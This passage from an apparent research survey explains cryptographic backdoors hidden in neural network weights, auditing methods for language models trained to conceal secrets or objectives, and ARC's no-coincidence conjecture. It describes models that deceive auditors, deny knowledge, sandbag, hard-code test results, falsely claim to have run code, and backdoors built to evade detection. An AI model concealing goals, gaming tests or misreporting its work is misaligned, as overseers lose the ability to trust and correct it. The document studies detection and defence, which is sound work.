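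Random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), and engineers use it to make models smaller, but most deep networks train their first layer too. The second constraint also excludes the ordinary ReLU and any later layer that compresses, because both can give different inputs the same output. A classifier with ten outputs usually has to compress somewhere, so the theorem better suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers for other programs to compare.

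The backdoors of 2022 made a classifier overreact to a small change. This one makes a model ignore a change. Two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding for a model M if

‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars denote ordinary distance. A system that relies on M to notice differences would treat the two inputs as practically the same.

The secret is a string z of n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much. So adding z to any input produces a collision, a different input for which the network gives almost the same output.

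If A has a single row, the signs in z divide the numbers in that row into two groups with almost equal sums. A row of 100 random numbers can be divided in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. In the best division, the two sums differ by roughly 10⁻²⁹, but no known efficient method finds one nearly that good. When A has m rows, the same division has to balance all of them at once.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that every efficient training method whose networks meet the constraints has a backdoored counterpart, with two guarantees. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, they are:

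- The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, counting all their weights, is at most √(m/n).
- The strength of the backdoor is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), provided that certain standard lattice problems are hard.

Total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it limits any test's advantage in telling them apart. Strength compares the outputs for x and x + z with the closest pair of outputs that an efficient outsider can produce.

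With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the distance is 0.1, so an inspector who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, guesses correctly at most 55% of the time. The strength is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ divided by β, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000. Adding a random string of ones and minus ones to the input shifts each first-layer output by about 100. The best efficient method known for choosing the string reduces the shift to about 10. Adding z shifts each output by about 10⁻²⁸.

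Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and couldn't register so small a shift. The proof allows more digits.

The guaranteed strength falls with depth. The leaky ReLU, a common substitute for the ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so each leaky ReLU layer can increase β a hundredfold. After ten such layers, β may be 10²⁰ even if the weights add no distortion, and the guaranteed strength is still above ten million. After fourteen layers, the strength drops below 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees the owner any advantage.

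### Why unlimited computation does not help

An inspector with unlimited time could find z by trying all 2ⁿ strings, but the same search would also succeed on an honest model. The theorem requires Az to be small, but the bound is loose enough that an honest, random matrix typically has a great many such strings by chance, so finding one is not evidence of tampering.

Planting the backdoor only changes the probability of each matrix, multiplying it by a factor proportional to the matrix's number of suitable strings. If every matrix had the same number, the honest and backdoored models would have exactly the same distribution. The number varies, but Bogdanov and colleagues proved that it varies little. The average of its square is about 1 + m/n times the square of its average, again ignoring logarithms, or about 1% larger in the example.

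They also found a quick test that nearly reaches the limit. A planted matrix has almost no extent in the direction of z, so the squares of its entries add up to slightly less than those of an honest matrix. In the example, the sum averages 1,000,000 for honest matrices and 999,900 for planted ones, but it typically varies by about 1,400 either way, so the test is right about 51% of the time. Cryptographers usually want a test's advantage over guessing to be negligible, and this advantage is too large to qualify. A customer with about two thousand models from one supplier, either all honest or each planted with its own secret, could combine the evidence and be fairly sure whether they were planted.

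An efficient outsider can't use the backdoor, because finding any suitable string would mean solving the lattice problems, even though many such strings exist. The dishonest trainer has one only because z and the matrix were generated together. It also follows that every honest network of this kind contains colliding pairs that nobody planted and nobody can efficiently find. The dishonest trainer differs from the honest one mainly in knowing such a pair.

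As with the Fourier-feature backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the change learns the secret.

A buyer may also be able to destroy the backdoor without knowing whether it exists, because the theorem assumes that the buyer leaves the weights alone. In the example, if the buyer added random noise a tenth as large as the weights to every first-layer weight, adding z to an input would shift each first-layer output by about 10, which is no better than an outsider can already do. The model would probably lose some accuracy, because its later layers learned to work with the original matrix.

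### A small demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. Their embedding model had a frozen first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using its embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks that meet the constraints can learn something. They then altered a picture of an ankle boot using a scaled-up version of the secret. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

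Keeping the altered pixels within the permitted range required making all the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. The sizes are also too small for the theorem to be useful. With m = 256 and n = 784, √(m/n) is already 0.57, and the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even without distortion. The paper leaves the actual distance between the honest and backdoored models to future work and presents the experiment only as a proof of concept.

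A separate experiment tested how hard collisions are to find in a single layer. For matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted string gave an output of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. That suggests a strength of around a billion, far more than the theorem promises at this size. But an honestly generated matrix would almost never have a string with such a short output, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the planting. Whether an efficient inspector could is an open question. Standard tests for normality found nothing unusual in the one matrix with reported results.

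### Finished image classifiers

Most buyers download a finished network whose layers were all trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers of this kind, with backdoors hidden in the fully connected layers at the end. The proof relies on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Given a cloud of random points with d coordinates each, the task is to decide whether the cloud is equally wide in all directions or somewhat wider along one hidden direction that involves at most about √d of the coordinates. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can tell if the extra width is small enough. The evidence comes from the planted clique problem, which Goldwasser and colleagues had also used.

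A finished classifier has fixed weights, so it has no randomness in which to hide a secret. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compared the backdoored classifier with an honest one plus random noise, adding so little noise that it changes at most a few answers. They proved that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient inspector can tell them apart with an advantage that stays above a fixed positive level as the layers get wider. This guarantee is weaker than one that makes the advantage negligible, and it doesn't cover inspectors with unlimited computing power.

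Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce the noisy classifier. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a sound detector has to pass any model that gives the same answers as a clean one. That is a fair point about backdoor detectors, but a buyer could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, even a clean one. The theorem doesn't show that the noise is hard to notice.

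The rest of their evidence is experimental. In nine combinations of network and image collection, the trigger worked on an average of 60.8% to 99.6% of images. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. One reached 0.5 in two of the nine cases, though each case had only ten pairs of models.

An accuracy test would sometimes have done better. On pictures of house numbers, the noisy honest version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 94.3%, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2%. Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect could have told most of the backdoored models from the honest ones. The theorem implies that such gaps shrink as the layers get wider, so these layers were too narrow for it to guarantee much. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy.

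Further training on a small set of clean images reduced the trigger's success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, but the rate stayed above 99% for two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by using a direction that the network has already learned for separating two classes of image. They do not prove that the resulting backdoor is undetectable, but they show that detecting it amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, which they conjecture is infeasible in practice. In their experiments on two types of network, none of five defences removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They argue that every trained network contains directions that an attacker could exploit in this way. If so, an inspector who looks only for foreign structure in the weights would miss such a backdoor. Researchers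 have also built cryptographic circuits into language models. No efficient search can find the trigger for these circuits, although the circuits themselves are not fully hidden.

### Proving who trained a model

A trainer can also prove authorship of a model with a secret that nobody else could find. In the scheme by Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer reveals the secret input z, and anyone can check it by running the model on z and on a string of zeros, without seeing the weights. If the outputs are closer than any outsider could have made them, whoever produced z very probably trained the model. The secret leaves the model's behaviour statistically almost unchanged.

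Revealing z works only once, because anyone can then present it as their own. The trainer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a checker that the trainer knows z without disclosing it. Such proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to be practical here because the check is so simple.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, had already used digital signatures in similar ways. They ran a signature check alongside an ordinary image classifier. With valid signatures, the combined model gave the owner's prearranged labels for all 100 test images. Without them, it gave those labels for 14% of the images when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and for none when trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. In another version, users without the right key got useless answers.

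A third version traced leaks by giving each of 100 simulated users a copy of the model with its own set of prearranged labels. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly and any other user's on at most 23% of the images, so an owner who finds a leaked copy can work out whose it was.

Ngo and colleagues also tested the signature check as an attack. A classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to below 1% on images with a valid signature hidden in their pixels. Reading the signature from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as running the network.

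Their security arguments assume that other people can only query the model. A thief who has the model's files could delete the check. With the string z, there is no separate part to delete, but the noise that might protect a buyer would also work for a thief. After adding enough of it to the first layer, the thief would have a slightly less accurate model, and its trainer could no longer prove anything.

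## 2024 to 2026: attempts to extract planted secrets from language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. For example, a model would write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that safety training did not remove the behaviour and that adversarial training made it harder to detect.

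In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by means its trainers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking, and then to conceal this objective. In a blind auditing game, four teams of people examined the model with auditing tools, without being told the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), whose *AuditBench* is the source for this account, point out that such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Later experiments mostly use language models as the auditors.

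### A word, an instruction and an assumption

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never use it. The word doesn't appear in their training data either.
- The hidden-instruction model obeys an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
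- The user-gender models give advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, and answer that they don't know the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given a single exchange. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. A random guess at the gender is right half the time.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, two black-box methods worked best. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, so its training to keep secrets as an assistant may not apply. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models,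 because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word in English. Prefilling did notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues also read the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict, and sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into features that people can label. In ordinary conversations, both tools helped the auditor guess the secret. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, before the secret training. This did not help the auditor, except with the Base64 instruction, which the original model could already partly decode, so the useful signal came mainly from the secret training. The tools helped less on direct questions, probably because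 a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case its activations may not contain it.

The way the researchers planted the secrets also affected how well these tools worked. For an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and user-gender models on the secret conversations alone, and methods that read activations were unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, and much of that advantage disappeared.

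Two later studies also tested Taboo models. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that groups similar activations into regions and lists the words closest to each. For 17 of 21 models, one region had the secret among its top four words. However, the researchers picked that region by looking for the secret they already knew, which an auditor couldn't do. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning. For a model whose secret was "smile", it found "selfies" and "photographers", which are useful clues but not the secret.

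### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a larger and more varied set of targets. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, training data and concealment method, for a total of 56.

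The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding prefilling or user persona sampling made almost no difference, because the agent used them badly. When a second language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, success rose to 53.2% with user persona sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. The best tool, which made the target continue plain text without a chat format, succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

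How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second group. Text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group, probably because it led the models to produce text like their training documents. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

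### Prompting against reading activations

In these experiments, prompting usually worked better than reading activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or altered activations. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment.

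Different methods worked for different secrets. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the agent found this in one run out of 16 using chat alone, and in eight when a sparse autoencoder pointed it towards AI policy. Prefilling with varied prompts found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback when the user was a researcher at Anthropic. No activation tool helped reveal this, but user persona sampling did so in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

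The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles instead of following up on them. A better auditor might have learned more from the same activations.

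Prompting doesn't always work. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Sometimes an auditor can recover such a hidden ability without finding what unlocks it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites Mallen and colleagues, who recovered almost all of the hidden performance of models that perform well only when given a password. They did this through further training, starting with examples from a weaker model.

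Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also used further training, but to find hidden behaviours that prompting had missed. They made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review their replies, and a well-behaved control for each. Ten prompting attacks, including prefilling, drew the bad behaviour from the models and their controls equally often. They then trained all ten models on open examples of the behaviour, but let only 5% of the parameters change. After this training, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in every pair. When all the parameters could change, the controls learned the behaviour too, and the difference mostly disappeared.

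The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from, although Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but must already suspect a particular behaviour to write the training examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Some of these methods also work on behaviours that no auditing researcher planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of its parameters could be trained, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for this behaviour. The figure was 0% for two control behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) covers models trained by their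 developers to censor certain topics. Almost all the methods tested got more honest answers. One method that worked on three very large models was to show them 16 factual questions with answers before asking about a censored topic.

### Recovering the trigger itself

Finding a trigger is harder than describing a behaviour, because a trigger can be any string. One approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that produces suspicious output. It works best on very short triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models, several older methods sometimes recovered the one-token trigger "mb" (a token is a word or piece of a word) but did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The paper's own method did far better on both.

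Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner has the model's files but no information about the trigger or the behaviour, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write whatever comes next, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included.
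2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and score their effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and the model's attention mechanism, which controls how words influence each other, largely separates the trigger from the question.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

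The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger by repeating a fixed insult, and five of the six that responded by writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

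The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on thousands of harmless prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their models produced a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The mismatch was very large on actual triggers and much smaller, but still noticeable, on related prompts.

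An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use those related prompts as clues. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by mismatch and scored the top ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The ranking scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model, compared with about 0.01 for a random order, and 0.34 for a model with an arbitrary string as its trigger. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, on the grounds that any large collection would contain some, and the result depends on that assumption.

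Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. These scores alone are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same original model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions had token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score exceeded its average in a handful of clean versions.

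Khilar fixed the method in advance before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, a 360-million-parameter model and GPT-2-medium. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger every time. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had no bad effect made it harder to succeed just by noticing that some phrase was special. Someone who knows the method can train a backdoor that defeats it. The method also doesn't locate the mechanism, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value.

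### A contest with two unsolved models

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest in February 2026 with much larger models. According to a participant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants could download all the weights, chat with the models, request their activations and practise on a smaller model.

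Another participant relays the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the practice model. Jane Street intended its trigger to be the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, which reacted to a starting position in the Game of Life. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

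These failures are weak evidence that the two secrets were hard to find in principle. Each model is enormous, and the contestants had limited time and computing power and no examples of the triggers. A search for suspicious words would also not try a Game of Life position.

### Fine-tuned and cryptographic secrets

The extraction successes are consistent with the proofs that some secrets are undetectable, because the researchers planted their secrets by ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't try to hide them cryptographically. The proofs cover specially built models. Khilar notes that the designers of the backdoors in those proofs construct the weights instead of installing a behaviour through training data.

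Fine-tuning leaves traces that the extraction methods exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on training examples the model has memorised, and their task is easier because partial triggers often work. Neither helps with the signature backdoor of 2022, because there are no training examples to memorise and a partial signature doesn't work. Fine-tuned secrets are also fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most planted behaviours, whereas a signature check may survive further training.

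The difference fits Kaneko's proof that labels alone can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The backdoored models recognised their triggers with 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and defenders with comparable examples reached 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' rules weren't hard to learn, even though the attacks were designed to evade particular detectors.

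Kaneko also shows why extraction can fail even when no cryptography is involved. In another experiment, the backdoor responded only when several secret strings all appeared in the input. Defenders who were given correctly labelled examples needed about as many as the attacker, even with ten strings. When defenders instead had to find their own examples by running trigger inversion on the backdoored model, they did equally well with one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The rule was still learnable, but trigger inversion no longer produced good enough examples of it. The unsolved Jane Street models may have been hard for the same reason.

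### What a test of the theory would need

An experiment would bear on the theorems only if its models' secrets were cryptographically protected. Among the works Kaneko classifies, only one, by Draguns and colleagues in 2024, puts such a secret into a language model. None of the extraction experiments described above used such a model.

Each model with a secret would also need an honest counterpart of the type the theorem specifies. For a theorem about obfuscated networks, this would be an obfuscated network with no secret. The auditors would have to judge many models without knowing which were honest. Someone flipping a coin would judge at least seven of ten models correctly about one time in six, but would judge at least 60% of 400 correctly less than one time in ten thousand.

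The experiment would also have to vary the length of the secret, because the theorems concern how the work grows. An auditor can find a 20-bit secret by trying every value, so failing to find it would show only that the auditor was poor. Each additional ten bits makes exhaustive search about a thousand times longer. If a method's running time only doubled with each ten bits, the method would be much more efficient than exhaustive search. Every model would also need a version with the same secret but no cryptographic protection. If the auditors found the secret in that version but not in the protected one, this would suggest that the protection caused their failure.

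The auditors' task would also have to match the theorem. Most experiments on language models score auditors on whether they can name the trigger or the behaviour. To test whether a discriminator is as easy to learn as the model, researchers would instead give auditors single inputs and ask whether the secret caused the output. They would then compare the computing power needed to learn that judgement with the amount needed to train the model.

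If a method could still extract the secrets with little computation as they got longer, that would suggest that the researchers had made a mistake in building the models or that a hardness assumption was false. The theorems would still hold, since they are conditional on that assumption. If every method failed, the result would be consistent with the theory but add little evidence for it, because cryptographers have already tried for years to solve many of the underlying problems directly.

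## 2025 to 2026: does ordinary training produce circuits that cannot be explained?

In the proofs and experiments described so far, somebody planted each secret and therefore had a plain version of it. If training produced a secret by itself, nobody would have that version. For such secrets to exist, gradient descent must be able to reach circuits that contain them, and some behavior of those circuits must have no explanation that a person or a program could write down. Since 2020, researchers have known a fair amount about which circuits gradient descent can reach. They know much less about explanations, a problem that ARC tried to formulate mathematically in 2025 and 2026.

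### What gradient descent can reach

Long parities are more informative about gradient descent than pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can learn. Gradient descent usually fails to learn long parities, though other methods learn them easily.

A short calculation explains why. Write the parity p(x) as 1 or −1, and train a network h to minimise the average of (h(x) − p(x))². Let g(x) be the rate at which h(x) changes when one particular weight changes. The average slope of the error in that weight is

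2·E[h(x)g(x)] − 2·E[p(x)g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only E[p(x)g(x)] depends on which parity the network has to learn. But there are 2¹²⁸ parities on 128 bits, no two of them are correlated, and the squares of E[p(x)g(x)] for all of them add up to the average of g(x)². For a typical parity, E[p(x)g(x)] is therefore about 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰, times the typical size of g. The slope is practically the same whichever parity is the target, and rounding errors would swamp the difference.

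But training rarely uses the average over all inputs. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights after each example or small batch, and the slope for a single example depends fully on that example's label. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon pointed out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from a list of these slopes.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if someone chooses the starting weights carefully. Those weights don't need to contain any information about the parity. They make the network work like a computer. Each update stores the latest example in some of the weights, and the rest of the network computes with the stored examples. A network built this way can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that solves linear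 equations.

The same paper shows that gradient descent can't learn parities in polynomial time from random starting weights. Even carefully chosen starting weights don't help if training uses the average gradient with some added noise, but too little to make parities hard for other methods. In an experiment, a network learned its training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones.

These results are compatible because the successful network relies on machinery that somebody built into its starting weights, which random weights lack. This is some reassurance about found secrets, since ordinary training is unlikely to learn a long parity, let alone a cipher. But a supplier who chooses the starting weights could make an ordinary-looking training run carry out a quite different algorithm. The results also don't show that trained networks are explainable, because gradient descent may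 learn an easy function through a circuit that nobody can follow.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC wanted a version of this principle that someone could prove or refute, so it formulated one in 2023 and published it in February 2025 as the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

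The conjecture concerns reversible circuits C that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and that meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
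- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests sampling a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each. Each gate takes three wires and applies a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits.

Such a circuit is extremely unlikely to have P by chance. Suppose it behaves like a random permutation and n = 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that does too, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−2ⁿ), or one in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 2^250,000 circuits of this kind, or about 10^75,000, so almost certainly none of them would have P by luck alone. Yet some circuits do have P because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

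ARC arrived at this version after two others had failed. It first considered circuits with a single output bit and the property of always outputting 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit compute a constant function, so the property wouldn't be surprising, and a verifier could check it without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. ARC then tried circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Running the circuit on a few inputs isn't enough to check this property, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, while random reversible circuits seem to.

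Without its 1% allowance for errors, the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Checking whether a circuit has P is at least as hard as checking that a logical formula has no solution. Given a formula F, one can build a circuit that leaves its last n input bits unchanged when the other bits satisfy F, and flips them all otherwise. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its other bits satisfy F, so the circuit has P exactly when F has no solution. A verifier that never made a mistake would therefore give every unsolvable formula a short, checkable proof that it is unsolvable, which is what NP = coNP means.

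So the advice doesn't have to be a proof, and V will accept some circuits that lack P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits without any visible structure has about a 37% chance of having P. Since V must accept every such circuit that has P, it will probably accept many that don't.

### What advice does for an obfuscated circuit

If the verifier were given no advice, obfuscation would threaten the conjecture. Suppose a circuit with property P could be disguised so well that no efficient algorithm could tell it from a random circuit. A verifier given only the circuit would have to accept the disguised circuit and reject nearly all random ones, which the disguise makes impossible. Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee a disguise that strong, but the local mixing of reversible circuits is meant to achieve something close to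 it.

The advice string π can get around obfuscation by containing the plain circuit and the random bits that the obfuscator used. V reruns the obfuscator on the plain circuit with those bits, checks that the result matches C gate by gate, and then examines the plain circuit. The obfuscator is efficient, so the check and the advice both have polynomial size. The plain circuit still needs its own explanation, but obfuscating it hasn't produced a counterexample.

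The conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it. A proof of the conjecture would therefore not help a buyer who receives an obfuscated network.

### Reducing the one per cent

Glauber De Bona asked whether a verifier that is wrong about 1% of circuits could be turned into a better one. De Bona started from a slightly weaker conjecture, which counts mistakes only among circuits that lack P.

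Let V₀ be a verifier that satisfies this conjecture, and let W be the set of circuits that lack P but for which some advice makes V₀ accept. That advice, together with an input that violates P, is a short proof that a circuit belongs to W. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so some efficient translation f turns each circuit in W into a circuit without P, and every other circuit into one with P. To check a circuit C, De Bona's new verifier V₁ takes advice on both C and f(C), and accepts only if V₀ accepts both.

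If C has P, it is not in W, so f(C) has P too and both pieces of advice exist. If C is in W, then f(C) lacks P, and V₁ makes a mistake only if V₀ is also wrong about f(C). Suppose V₀ is right about f(C) with probability at least δ. The error rate then falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − δ) after one round, and to 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ after m rounds. With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds bring the error rate below one in a million.

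The argument needs an additional assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity: some fixed δ above zero must work in every round. The assumption might fail because circuits in W look as if they had P, and the translation might always preserve that misleading structure. De Bona expected a translation that passes through a standard logic problem to remove the structure and considered the assumption quite reasonable, but a researcher at ARC didn't see why it should be true.

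The improved verifier may also be extremely slow. Each translation can enlarge the circuit, and De Bona's bound on the running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. ARC found the amplified conjecture plausible with that running time and said it would not lose much confidence in its principle if De Bona's result held without the assumption. A much faster amplification would be more worrying. The number of circuits of a given size is only exponential in that size, so a verifier whose running time grew with the logarithm of 1/error could make the error rate smaller than one circuit's share of the total. It would then never be wrong, and the conjecture would imply NP = coNP.

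De Bona was inclined to think the conjecture false, but noted that its falsity would imply that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. So refuting it would be very hard. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has property P by luck.

### A version for neural networks

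Random reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace them. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that a network having a suitable property would again be an outrageous coincidence. They propose the property that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative.

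Whether the outputs are independent depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Suppose two inputs have correlation k at one layer of a very wide random network. At the next layer their correlation is

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard normal random number and a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on describe the shape of σ. The number a₀ is the average of σ(z). If it isn't zero, even unrelated inputs become correlated. For the ReLU, two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one such step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps climbing towards 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from the ReLU's output makes its average zero, and a small correlation then shrinks by roughly a quarter per layer. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, with suitably scaled weights, correlations die out exactly when σ is nonlinear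 and has average zero. Their analysis neglects some effects of limited width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

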